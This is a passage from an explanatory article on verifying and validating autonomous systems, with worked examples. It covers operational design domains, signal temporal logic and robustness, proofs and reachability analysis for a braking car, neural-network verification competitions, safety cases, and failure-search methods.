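# Verification and validation of autonomous systems, from first tests to wider operation and repair in service

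## The system under test, its environment and its operating conditions

Verification and validation of autonomous systems means checking whether a machine that acts without a human operator, such as a driverless car, a pilotless aircraft or a software agent, behaves as its developers intend and as the people around it need. Developers do much of this work before release, in simulators, on test tracks and sometimes by mathematical proof. They resume it when something goes wrong in service, or when they want the system to run in places or weather they did not build it for.

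A United Nations forum adopted common international rules for autonomous road vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and must then keep monitoring and reporting how it performs (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The same company therefore has to win approval for a system and correct it afterwards. Whether both jobs call for the same methods depends on some distinctions that everyday speech blurs.

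### A car that has to stop

Take an invented car on a straight, level, dry road, driving at its top speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h). A stationary obstacle lies in its lane, and the car first detects it at a distance of 40 m. Half a second passes before the brakes act. From then on the car slows at a constant 7 m/s². The distance it needs to come to rest is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction delay and a the deceleration. The first term is the ground the car covers at full speed during the delay, here 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m. The second is the ground it covers while braking, 15²/(2 × 7), or about 16.1 m. Together they make 23.6 m, so the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

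### What belongs to the system

The *system under test* is the exact version of the hardware and software whose behaviour an engineer examines. For the braking car, that means its sensors, detection software, brakes and tyres. The *environment* is everything outside the system that affects it, including the road surface, the light, the obstacle and other drivers. A *disturbance* is anything that happens in the environment that the system does not control, such as a pedestrian stepping out. Engineers usually count sensor errors as disturbances too, even though the sensor is on the vehicle, because the driving software does not control them.

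A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, for instance "the car comes to rest before it touches the obstacle". A *failure* is any violation of the specification, and a *counterexample* is a specific run in which one occurs. Specifications typically refer to the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. The example above involves both the obstacle and the car, so nobody can check it by examining the car alone.

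*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) expresses these notions mathematically. Cyber-physical systems are those in which software and physical parts interact over time. A sequence of disturbances x produces a sequence of states s = f(x), where f represents the system and its environment running together. The disturbances produce a failure when s violates the specification ψ. The survey holds the system and environment fixed, so only the disturbances can vary.

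That assumption is why the definition above includes the words "exact version". A software update replaces f with a different function, so test results from the old f are evidence about the new one only if someone can argue that the change does not affect those results. That argument may be hard to make for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

Engineers choose where to draw the system's boundary, and that choice affects what they have to test. LESS Lab, a research group at the University of Virginia, teaches this using the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft carried software, MCAS, whose purpose was to prevent stalls. A faulty sensor led it to force the nose down, the pilots had to override it by hand, and two crashes killed 346 people. The lab asks students, "What is the system here?" If it is the software alone, the false sensor reading is a disturbance and the pilots are part of the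 environment. If it is the aircraft together with its crew, the sensor fault lies inside the system, and a test has to include what the crew do in the seconds after it. Either boundary is legitimate, but an engineer who picks the narrow one makes an assumption about pilots that somebody has to check.

### Operating conditions

Developers design an autonomous driving system for a limited set of conditions, such as particular road types, speeds, weather and hours of the day. This set is called the *operational design domain*, or ODD. The usual reference is J3016, a vocabulary standard from the engineering society SAE International, which defines the ODD in terms of operating conditions and environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions.

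Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, complains that J3016 never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", and offers a stricter account. Start with the operational domain, meaning all the surroundings in which vehicles travel, and describe it by attributes such as road type or the presence of pedestrians. Each attribute has a range of possible values, and the operational domain is the set of all their combinations. The ODD is then the subset of combinations that satisfies a list of statements. Shakeri's own example allows a car to operate only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, and up to 60 km/h:

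(road type = motorway) and (pedestrian present = false) and (speed < 60 km/h)

In this scheme, monitoring the ODD on the road means repeatedly evaluating the formula on current sensor measurements. The car is inside its ODD exactly when the formula is true.

The example also shows how easily translation can change a boundary, since "up to 60" in the English sentence includes 60 km/h but the formula excludes it. Attributes that nobody mentions cause more trouble. Shakeri adopts what he calls a permissive assumption, under which a specification that leaves out an attribute allows every value of it. The three statements do not mention fog, so they allow the car to drive in fog even if the developer never considered it. In practice, as Shakeri acknowledges, a car can check only the attributes its sensors measure, and the methods for measuring them remain largely unstandardised.

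For the braking car, the ODD is a dry road and a speed of at most 15 m/s. The deceleration of 7 m/s² depends on the road as well as the brakes, and the distance of 40 m depends on the light and the obstacle as well as the sensor.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* establishes that a system meets its specification, and *validation* establishes that it does what people need in the conditions where they will use it. Herrmann, who teaches at the University of Edinburgh, summarises these as asking whether the function is realised correctly and whether it is the correct function.

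A system can pass verification and fail validation, and this could happen under European law on automated valet parking. In valet parking, the car drives itself between a drop-off area and a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the car has to detect and stop before the "smallest relevant object". Testers place this object at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and just past the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the object, which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking feature can detect and react to.

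Suppose a manufacturer declares a child dummy one metre tall, specifies that the car must stop before any object of at least that size, and meets this specification at every location. Verification has succeeded, as far as tests can establish. But if the car is used in a garage underneath a nursery, where toddlers of 80 cm walk between the bays, it may run one over and still meet the specification. A separate clause of the regulation does require the feature to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the approval authority may demand further scenarios. However, no amount of testing against the manufacturer's specification would reveal that it leaves out smaller children.

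Vanderbilt University's slides *Requirements, Validation, and Risk* warn that "upholding a specification doesn't immunize you from system failure". "Failure" has its everyday meaning here. If it meant only a violated specification, the accident in the garage would not be a failure, and a search for failures would find nothing. Mathematical proof does not help either. Aniculaesei observes in a doctoral thesis on automated systems that methods applied at design time can use only the information engineers have then.

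Usage in the literature is looser than these definitions. Corso and colleagues write "safety validation" for what is often a check against a written specification, because they want to emphasize tests of full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions. Penguin Random House's description of a recent textbook puts both sampling and formal methods under "validation". The European regulation refers to test cases for the "verification" of the parking feature.

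### Opening the box, and two meanings of "formal"

Engineers who check a system differ in how much of it they can see. *White-box* analysis uses knowledge of the internals. Someone who knows the braking car's delay and deceleration can use the formula to work out whether it will stop, without a road test. *Black-box* analysis uses only inputs and outputs, so the engineer places obstacles in the car's path and observes whether it stops. *Gray-box* methods use partial knowledge of the internals.

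A white-box method can, in principle, prove that no failure exists, but it scales poorly to large systems because it has to consider every possible execution. Corso and colleagues noted in 2020 that engineers could prove properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for this. Such a large network is in practice a black box, even to people who have all its weights. Black-box testing works on almost any system, but it can't practicably prove that failures are absent. Tests that find no failure only raise confidence, however many are run.

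The word "formal" can cause confusion here because it has different meanings in mathematics and administration. Lecture slides from the University of York define *formal verification* as proving or disproving, by mathematical methods, that a system is correct with respect to a formal specification. The proof applies to a model of the system and covers every case the model allows. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, used the administrative meaning in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) when it wrote that the draft UN rules awaited "formal review and endorsement", an official procedure that involves no mathematical proof. European type-approval of a parking feature is also formal in the administrative sense, as the authority assesses the feature against technical specifications and sets the pass and fail criteria itself. A system can go through formal approval without being formally verified,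 or be formally verified without being approved to run anywhere.

### The order of the work

With the terms in place, the stages follow in a fairly natural order.

1. The developer fixes the version of the system and the ODD in which it is to operate.
2. Engineers write the specification, in plain language or in a notation such as temporal logic, which expresses requirements about events over time.
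3. They prove that a model of the system meets the specification, or test the system against it, or do both.
4. A regulator, a certifier or the developer itself decides whether the system may operate. This decision is the *approval*, and it often rests on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
5. The system operates, and its developer watches how it performs.
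6. A failure in service sends the developer back to an earlier stage. So does a wish to widen the ODD, for example from dry roads to wet ones.

The draft UN rules cover much the same topics. According to NHTSA, they include requirements for the driving task, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, explains that manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them, and use what they learn to refine their earlier hazard identification.

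### From a V to a loop

Engineers have long drawn the early stages as a letter V, in what is called the classical *V-model*. The left leg goes from requirements down to detailed design, engineers build the system at the bottom, and the right leg goes up through tests of larger and larger parts, ending with a test of the whole system against its original requirements. RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* illustrates the left leg with a braking system. Engineers set a safety goal (sufficient braking under all conditions), derive a safety concept with redundancy such as dual brake circuits, break that concept down into technical requirements, and only then develop hardware and software.

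The classical V-model suits parts whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance. Engineers cannot write such a detailed design for a detector that learned from images, because much of its behaviour comes from its training data. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an "iterative data-based" version, which gives data its own place on both legs of the V and connects the end of the V to its beginning.

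Ullrich and colleagues start the left leg of their process with the operational design domain (ODD). In the example they sketch, this is German highways, with the car itself driving at up to 120 km/h and other traffic at up to 160 km/h. Engineers narrow the ODD to the function they are building, such as overtaking or merging, and then translate the result into a description of the data the function will need. Ullrich and colleagues regard this translation as a weak point because meaning gets lost when traffic experts hand over to machine learning experts. Engineers then define the permitted range of architectures and of data, choose one architecture, and produce a large simulated dataset. The last step of the left leg is developing the system.

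The right leg has five evaluations, each closer to real traffic than the one before:

- a test on simulated data that the developers held back from training;
- a test on recorded real data, after they have adapted the system to such data;
- silent testing, in which the system receives live input on the road but does not control the car;
- a test in which it does control the car, for example on a proving ground;
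- field operation on a larger scale.

In their account, the system can be verified on the proving ground, but validating it requires testing in the field. The system then goes into operation and is monitored. When monitoring reveals a deficiency, the cycle starts again, beginning with refining the ODD.

| | Classical V-model | Iterative data-based V-model |
|---|---|---|
| Course of the work | One pass from requirements to final test | A loop that returns to the ODD |
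| Simulated and real data | No prescribed role | Separate stages for each |
| Monitoring in service | Outside the model | A stage of the model |
| Suitable systems, as Ullrich and colleagues rate them | Traditional | Traditional, AI-based and mixed |
| Argument that the system is safe | The developer supplies it | The developer supplies it |

The people who proposed the new model also gave the ratings. They call their highway application an academic illustration, and it does not describe a car that anyone built this way. They also say that following the process does not by itself make a system safe.

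When a system fails one of the evaluations, Ullrich and colleagues have engineers look for the level at which the error arose. If the data that caused the failure fell within the range set for the dataset, the engineers generated the dataset badly. If the data fell outside that range but within the broader description of the data, they drew the range too narrowly. They return to the level at fault and revise what comes after it. For a deficiency in service, Ullrich and colleagues prescribe repeating the whole loop from the ODD onwards. They also prescribe withdrawing the approval if an unforeseen condition has had, or could have, catastrophic consequences. They see something similar in what happened to Cruise, a US robotaxi company, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian. Under this rule, a repair in service goes through the same stages as the original approval, but they offer no evidence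 that every repair needs all of those stages or that the stages are enough.

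## Stating a requirement precisely and proving that it holds

Engineers usually receive a requirement as an English sentence, and they must translate it into mathematics before they can prove that a system meets it. For example, under one aviation rule, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Specialists call a breach a near mid-air collision. A notation for this rule needs numbers for the two distances, a logical "and" to combine them, and a way to state that the rule applies throughout the flight.

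### The aircraft rule as a formula

*Temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with operators about time. Linear temporal logic, which dates from the late 1970s, suits signals that are either true or false and change in discrete steps. Distances and speeds are real numbers that change continuously. For these, engineers often use *signal temporal logic* (STL), which its inventors first proposed for electronic circuits. Its simplest statements compare a signal with a number, as in d_h < 500, where d_h is the horizontal separation in feet. The signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) combine such statements, and three operators place them in time:

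- G φ ("always"): φ holds at every moment from now on;
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some moment from now on;
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): φ₂ holds at some moment, and φ₁ holds at every moment before it.

An operator can carry a time interval. The formula F[0,100](d_goal < 10) requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. With d_v for the vertical separation, Corso and colleagues state the aircraft rule as

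G[0,∞) ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

STL describes properties of a single run. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate these from properties that depend on many runs, such as the mean time to failure. So STL can express "no collision" but not "less than one collision in a billion hours", and regulators often care about such rates.

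### How close a run comes to breaking the rule

A formula is either true or false of a given run. Its *robustness* is a number that also shows by how much. A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that the run violates it. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

- the statement d_h < 500 scores 500 − d_h;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two scores;
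- "always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" the largest.

For the aircraft rule, these steps give

ρ = min over time of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100)

At each moment the larger margin counts, because one adequate separation is enough. The run as a whole scores as low as its worst moment. Here is a run with three measurements, in feet:

| Step | d_h | d_v | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger margin |
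|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 50 | 300 | −50 | 300 |
| 2 | 600 | 80 | 100 | −20 | 100 |
| 3 | 450 | 130 | −50 | 30 | 30 |

The smallest number in the last column is 30, so the run satisfies the rule with a robustness of 30. If the vertical separation at the last step had been 90 feet, the margins would have been −50 and −10, and the run would have violated the rule with a robustness of −10.

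The rule applies at every moment, but the table covers only three. If both distances change at a steady rate between steps 2 and 3, then three fifths of the way through, the aircraft are 510 feet apart horizontally and 110 feet apart vertically. The robustness at that point is 10, so the aircraft come closer to a violation than any of the measurements shows.

Testers also use robustness to guide a search towards failures. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate the robustness measure. Here, a margin of 30 feet counts the same horizontally and vertically, although aircraft fly much faster horizontally than they climb.

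### What a proof has to establish

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ. The question is whether the system and its environment, running together, satisfy the property:

S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

The sign ∥ joins the two models into one, and ⊨ means "satisfies". According to Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, this means the formula must be true for every run that results from a permitted initial state and a permitted course of inputs. A "yes" therefore covers infinitely many runs, though a single counterexample is enough to establish a "no". Many tools can also stop without an answer, which is not evidence either way.

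Seshia and colleagues stretch the term "formal verification" to include simulations that check runs against a formal specification, although these cannot deliver the "yes".

### Proving that the braking car stops

The car that has to stop for a stationary obstacle is simple enough for a proof by hand. Let g be the gap between car and obstacle and v the car's speed. The specification is

F(v = 0) ∧ G(g > 0)

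The car must eventually come to rest, and it must never touch the obstacle. The first condition rules out a car that creeps forward for ever without arriving, and the second rules out one that comes to rest by hitting the obstacle.

The ODD allows any speed up to 15 m/s. Suppose also that the delay is at most 0.5 s, that the constant deceleration is at least 7 m/s² and that the car detects the obstacle at 40 m or more. There are infinitely many combinations of these values, but checking one is enough, because the stopping distance d = v·t + v²/(2a) grows with the speed v and the delay t, and shrinks as the deceleration a increases. The distance is therefore longest when v = 15 m/s, t = 0.5 s and a = 7 m/s². In that case, already worked out, the car needs 23.6 m of the available 40 m, so it stops in time throughout its ODD.

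The shortcut works only because increasing any one quantity always moves the result in the same direction. It would fail for a pedestrian crossing in front of a car that does not brake. A fast car passes ahead of him and a slow one passes behind him, but at some speed in between the car hits him. Checking only the highest speed would miss the collision.

The proof assumes a straight, level, dry road, brakes that reach full force as soon as the delay ends, a stationary obstacle and, most importantly, detection that never fails at 40 m. The car needs only 23.6 m to stop. If its camera takes ten pictures a second, the detector can miss the obstacle in ten successive pictures and the car will still stop in time, because the obstacle is detected at 25 m. After eleven misses, the detector finds the obstacle at 23.5 m and the car hits it at about 1 m/s. If the detector never finds the obstacle,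 the car hits it at 15 m/s, but the theorem is still valid because it covers only cases in which the obstacle is detected at 40 m.

### Theorem proving

Most systems have no single worst case that is easy to check. In *theorem proving*, a person derives the property from the model's equations, using software that checks the inferences and finds some of them itself. These proofs often use an *invariant*, a set of states that the system cannot leave. For the braking car, a suitable invariant uses m = g − v²/14, the gap that will remain once a car slowing at 7 m/s² has stopped. The proof for that deceleration takes three steps.

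1. When the brakes begin to act, the car has covered at most 7.5 m, so the gap is at least 32.5 m. The term v²/14 is at most 16.1 m. Hence m is at least 16.4 m.
2. During braking the gap shrinks at the rate v, and the speed falls at the rate 7. So m changes at the rate −v + (2v × 7)/14, which is zero, and m stays constant.
3. Since v²/14 is never negative, the gap g is never smaller than m. It therefore stays at 16.4 m or more until the car stops.

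The car comes to rest after at most 15/7, or about 2.1, seconds of braking, which settles the "eventually" half of the specification.

A computer can check the second step easily, but somebody first has to think of m. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan report that users of theorem provers for such systems often have to supply lemmas and choose a strategy when the automatic search fails. They add that researchers have nevertheless used the approach on adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead.

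### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* needs less human insight. A program starts from all permitted initial states, computes every state the system could be in a short time later, and repeats. If none of those states is unsafe, this proves that the system is safe for the period covered. The program can also work backwards from the unsafe states and check whether any initial state leads to them.

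Computing exactly which states a system can reach is often impossible. For some classes of system, the question of whether an unsafe state is reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. The question is decidable for systems whose only continuous quantities are clocks, but it can become undecidable if even one clock can be paused. Tools therefore enclose the reachable states in a simpler shape, such as a box or a polyhedron, which also contains some unreachable states. If the shape contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one. An overlap may be a false alarm, because the unsafe states inside the shape may be unreachable.

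The braking car shows both outcomes. The calculation divides the braking into half-second steps and assumes that the car travels through each step at the speed it had when the step began. This overestimates the distance, so it cannot hide a collision. The speeds are 15, 11.5, 8, 4.5 and 1 m/s, which give 20 m of braking and, with the delay, 27.5 m altogether. This is less than the 40 m detection distance, which proves that the car stops in time. If detection came at 27 m, the same calculation could not rule out a collision, although the car would really stop 3.4 m short. Quarter-second steps reduce the estimate to 25.5 m, which is enough to prove that the car would stop in time. Greater precision takes more computing time, which can become prohibitive with many variables.

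### Proofs about neural networks

The detector in a modern car is likely to be a neural network. Nobody can write down its behaviour as a short formula, but its individual operations are simple. Each layer computes weighted sums, and many networks pass each sum through a *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Verifying a network usually means checking whether its output meets a condition for every input in a given region.

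A toy network has one input x between −1 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. The claim to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. A verifier that propagates ranges through the network calculates that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the claim because the calculation ignores that the two units are never both positive. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. The first unit is always 0 when x is negative, and the second is always 0 when x is positive. The output is therefore at most 1 on both halves, which proves the claim.

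Real verifiers do the same on a larger scale, using a procedure called *branch and bound*. They compute bounds, split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeat until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. A verifier is useful only if its bounds rule out nearly all of these without examining them individually.

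### From ACAS X to the networks of 2026

Aircraft collision avoidance was an early serious test of both theorem proving and network verification. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn pilots of approaching aircraft and advise them how to avoid a collision. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues published a machine-checked proof showing in which configurations its advice is safe, given explicit assumptions about how the aircraft move. The theorem concerned safe advice in general, so they then compared these configurations with the advice that a development version gave. They found conflicts, which showed the developers where to look in the real system.

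ACAS Xu, a variant for unmanned aircraft, advises on turns, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to give that advice. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues verified properties of these networks with a program called Reluplex. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. Reluplex proved that the networks tested never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It also checked whether "clear of conflict" is ever the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and found cases where it is on most of the networks it tried. These errors seem more likely to cause needless turns than collisions.

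Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that Reluplex runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In their competition, three of the 13 tools settled all 186 checks on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so even 186 proofs would not show that a series of turns keeps two aircraft apart.

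The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The next table gives the best result for four groups of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
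| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The proposers removed many easy problems from the group with 100 classes, so these success rates do not represent networks in general. The table suggests that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The generators are the largest networks in it, but only five numbers vary.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which was used in 18 problems. Those problems date from 2022, so networks of that size are not new to the competition. The 2026 problems also included transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Two of them had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because the proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible, and they classified about 60% of images correctly. For 2025, Kaulen,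 Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 groups of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but accuracy may suffer. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to be provably resistant to small changes in the image. One, trained for changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, classified 57% of the test images correctly, but a verifier could prove the answer stable for only 35%.

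*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests models up to the size of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether GPT-2's choice of next word stays the same under very small changes to the input. For one size of change, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. However, its bounds are reliable only when multiplied by a safety factor. A factor of 2 eliminated the wrong certificates in the trials, but trials cannot show that it always will, so the result is strong test evidence rather than a proof.

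### Using a proof in a safety case

A theorem that takes perfect detection for granted is of little direct help to anyone who has to decide whether a car may drive. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, propose a way to use it all the same. They divide the automated car into sensing, planning and acting, and write down what each has to do to prevent any impact with a pedestrian:

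- *Sensing*: a pedestrian within range never appears more than ε farther away than he is, and one in front of the car never appears to be behind it.
- *Planning*: whenever the situation is unsafe, the car requests maximum braking.
- *Acting*: the actual acceleration exceeds the requested one by at most δ.
- *ODD*: the car does not reverse, and pedestrians stay within a stated speed limit.

If a proof shows that these four statements together rule out impacts, an impact can happen only when at least one of them is false. With the ODD taken as given, the probability of an impact when a pedestrian appears is then at most

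p(sensing fails) + p(planning fails) + p(acting fails)

This limit holds even if the failures tend to occur together. It connects a temporal logic formula, which is true or false, to the kind of rate that STL cannot express.

The example from Krook and colleagues starts from a tolerable accident rate of one impact at 10 to 20 km/h per 1,000,000 hours. They assume that on urban roads with a speed of 70 km/h, the car meets a pedestrian in its path once in 10,000 hours, so at most 1% of these encounters may end in such an impact. An earlier method was to simulate the finished car and lower its speed until it met the target. In a case they recount, a car at 60 km/h had such an impact in 5% of encounters, or once in 200,000 hours, which was too often. They prefer to divide the 1% among the three components before anyone has built them. Engineers can then test the sensing largely on recorded data,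 and the recordings remain relevant when another component changes.

The same scheme tolerates impacts above 40 km/h only once in 1,000,000,000 hours, which lowers the allowance from 1% to one in 100,000 encounters. The stricter figure applies because the proof does not show how hard the car hits when an assumption fails, unless engineers can prove that weaker assumptions suffice to prevent severe impacts. Krook and colleagues chose the components' shares arbitrarily, offer no evidence for the assumption about pedestrians' speed, and say that the approach still needs case studies on complex systems. Their contribution is the structure of the argument, which replaces the assumption that detection never fails with a number that engineers can try to measure.

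### Five challenges for verified AI

Detection is hard to include in a proof, for reasons that Seshia and colleagues describe in general terms. They define *verified AI* as the goal of building AI systems that are provably correct with respect to mathematical requirements, and list five challenges, each with a proposed response.

| Challenge | What makes it hard | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
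| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list every relevant feature of rush-hour traffic, and a model that allows almost anything produces false alarms | Work out which assumptions the system needs, monitor them during operation, and gather data on human behaviour |
| Writing the specification | A mathematical definition of "pedestrian" for a camera image may not exist | Specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and infer approximate specifications for its parts |
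| Modelling a system that learns | It has thousands of parameters or more, and it may change as new data arrive | Build simpler abstractions, and have the learner supply explanations |
| Computing the answer | Most tools answer yes or no, while traffic also calls for probabilities and realistic test data | Develop randomised and quantitative methods |
| Designing for correctness | No theory covers the combination of learned and conventional parts | Derive components from specifications, and combine checks at design time with checks in operation |

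The braking proof follows their advice on specifications. Its formula uses only a gap and a speed, so nobody had to define an obstacle mathematically. However, the proof assumes that the system detects obstacles at 40 m, and that assumption still depends on what counts as an obstacle.

Progress since 2017 has been uneven. The competition results show progress in computing the answer, at least for yes-or-no questions about fixed networks. They are much weaker evidence of progress in modelling the environment, because the verifier is given the set of permitted inputs. Each image generator in the table above produces a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether the distance estimated from the picture matches. This is close to what must be checked for the braking car, but it covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce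 others.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof is only as good as the formula it establishes, and formulas are easy to get wrong. An engineer could translate the aircraft rule as "always at least 500 feet apart horizontally and at least 100 feet apart vertically":

G[0,∞)(d_h ≥ 500 ∧ d_v ≥ 100)

This rule sounds similar, but it requires both separations at once, so no aircraft could fly over another at any height. The three-step run that scored 30 under the correct rule scores −50 under this one.

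Other mistakes make a requirement too easy to satisfy. Suppose the braking car's specification says that whenever the car detects an obstacle, it stops within 3 seconds. A car with a broken camera satisfies this because it never detects anything. Omissions are harder to notice. The parking feature's specification, for example, left out toddlers.

Even the notation used to state a requirement can cause problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's first specification language lacked a well-defined syntax. Every team wrote its own software to read the language, and the tools accepted slightly different input. The version released in 2026 has a formal grammar.

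Defenders of formal methods can reply that English requirements contain the same mistakes, where they are harder to see. An engineer can evaluate a formula on example runs, including some that experts have already judged acceptable or dangerous, and a single disagreement between the formula's result and the experts' judgment reveals an error. One aircraft passing 2,000 feet above another would reveal the error in the mistranslated rule, and a run with the camera covered would reveal the one in the braking rule. This answers the objection about mistranslation but helps much less with omissions, because someone has to think of the toddler before they can add her to the examples.

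### When the model is not the machine

The other standard objection is that a proof covers only a model of the machine that could hurt people. One difference between the model and the machine is arithmetic. Many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the boundary may therefore count as a violation in one calculation and not in another. Under stricter rules the organisers introduced in 2026, a reported counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the specification without any tolerance when they run the network on a fixed reference setup.

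Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for an unfinished newcomer with a faulty output routine. They recorded one for the winner and none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its developers had created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. Verifiers can in principle output a proof that a separate program checks, and the organisers hope to require this eventually. Until then, confidence that a network is safe depends partly on trusting the verifier.

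Better tools can reduce rounding errors and bugs, but the gap between the modelled road and the real one is a different kind of problem. The best response to it is that a proof at least lists the assumptions it depends on. Krook and colleagues turn these assumptions into requirements that engineers can test one by one. Seshia and colleagues want the system to monitor its assumptions while it operates, and report that researchers have extracted suitable assumptions in simple cases.

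A *runtime monitor*, a component that checks such assumptions during operation, works well for the car's brakes because it can compare the measured deceleration with 7 m/s². It works badly for detection, because a monitor that relies on the same camera gets no sign of an obstacle that the detector misses. A second sensor may help, but it also misses some obstacles, and engineers have to test how often both fail together.

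## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

The proof about the braking car does not cover its detector, which is left to testing. If the detector misses the obstacle in the first eleven pictures, the car hits it. A tester can ask whether this can happen, how it would most likely happen, or how often it happens. Corso and colleagues treat these questions as separate tasks, and answering one usually does not answer the others.

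### Three tasks

Write x for a sequence of disturbances, p(x) for its probability, f(x) for the run that results and ψ for the specification.

- *Falsification*: find any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
- *Most-likely failure analysis*: among all x for which f(x) violates ψ, find the one with the largest p(x).
- *Failure probability estimation*: compute P_fail = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}]. The term 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p.

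A car that never brakes takes 27 pictures on its way to the obstacle, so let x be a sequence of 27 misses and detections. Suppose the detector misses the obstacle in one picture out of ten, independently of the other pictures. Falsification is the search for any one sequence that begins with eleven misses, even 27 misses in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁷. The most likely failure is eleven misses followed by sixteen detections, with a probability of 0.1¹¹ × 0.9¹⁶, or about 1.9 × 10⁻¹². The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all 65,536 sequences that begin with eleven misses, which is 10⁻¹¹.

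Engineers who want to repair a system need examples of failures, preferably likely ones. Whoever approves the system needs the failure probability. Falsification, which searches for any failure, does not require a model of how likely the disturbances are, but finding likely failures and estimating the failure probability both do.

### Three ways to search

Drawing sequences at random from p would take about 100 billion runs to produce one failure. Search algorithms use a *cost*, a number that falls as a run comes closer to failure. The cost can be robustness or the smallest distance between two vehicles. For the braking car, the cost is the gap left once the car has stopped. The gap is 16.4 m if the detector finds the obstacle at once, and each picture missed before the first detection reduces it by 1.5 m. A negative value means a collision.

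*Optimisation* treats the whole sequence as one object. A simple version starts with 27 coin tosses, changes one randomly chosen picture at a time, and keeps the change unless the gap grows. Of the 27 possible changes at any moment, only turning the first detection into a miss helps. The search still finds a collision after about 150 runs on average, compared with about 2,000 if every run used fresh coin tosses. On harder problems, it can get stuck at a sequence that every small change makes worse. Simulated annealing, a common remedy, sometimes accepts a worse sequence to escape.

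*Path planning* builds the sequence step by step and stores the states it reaches. From each state it can try both a miss and a detection, then continue from the resulting state in which the car is not yet braking. Eleven such choices take 22 short simulation steps and no complete run. A widely used planner, the rapidly-exploring random tree, grows towards states it has not visited. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab describes using it to test adaptive cruise control, where it found failures caused by complicated movements of the car ahead that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

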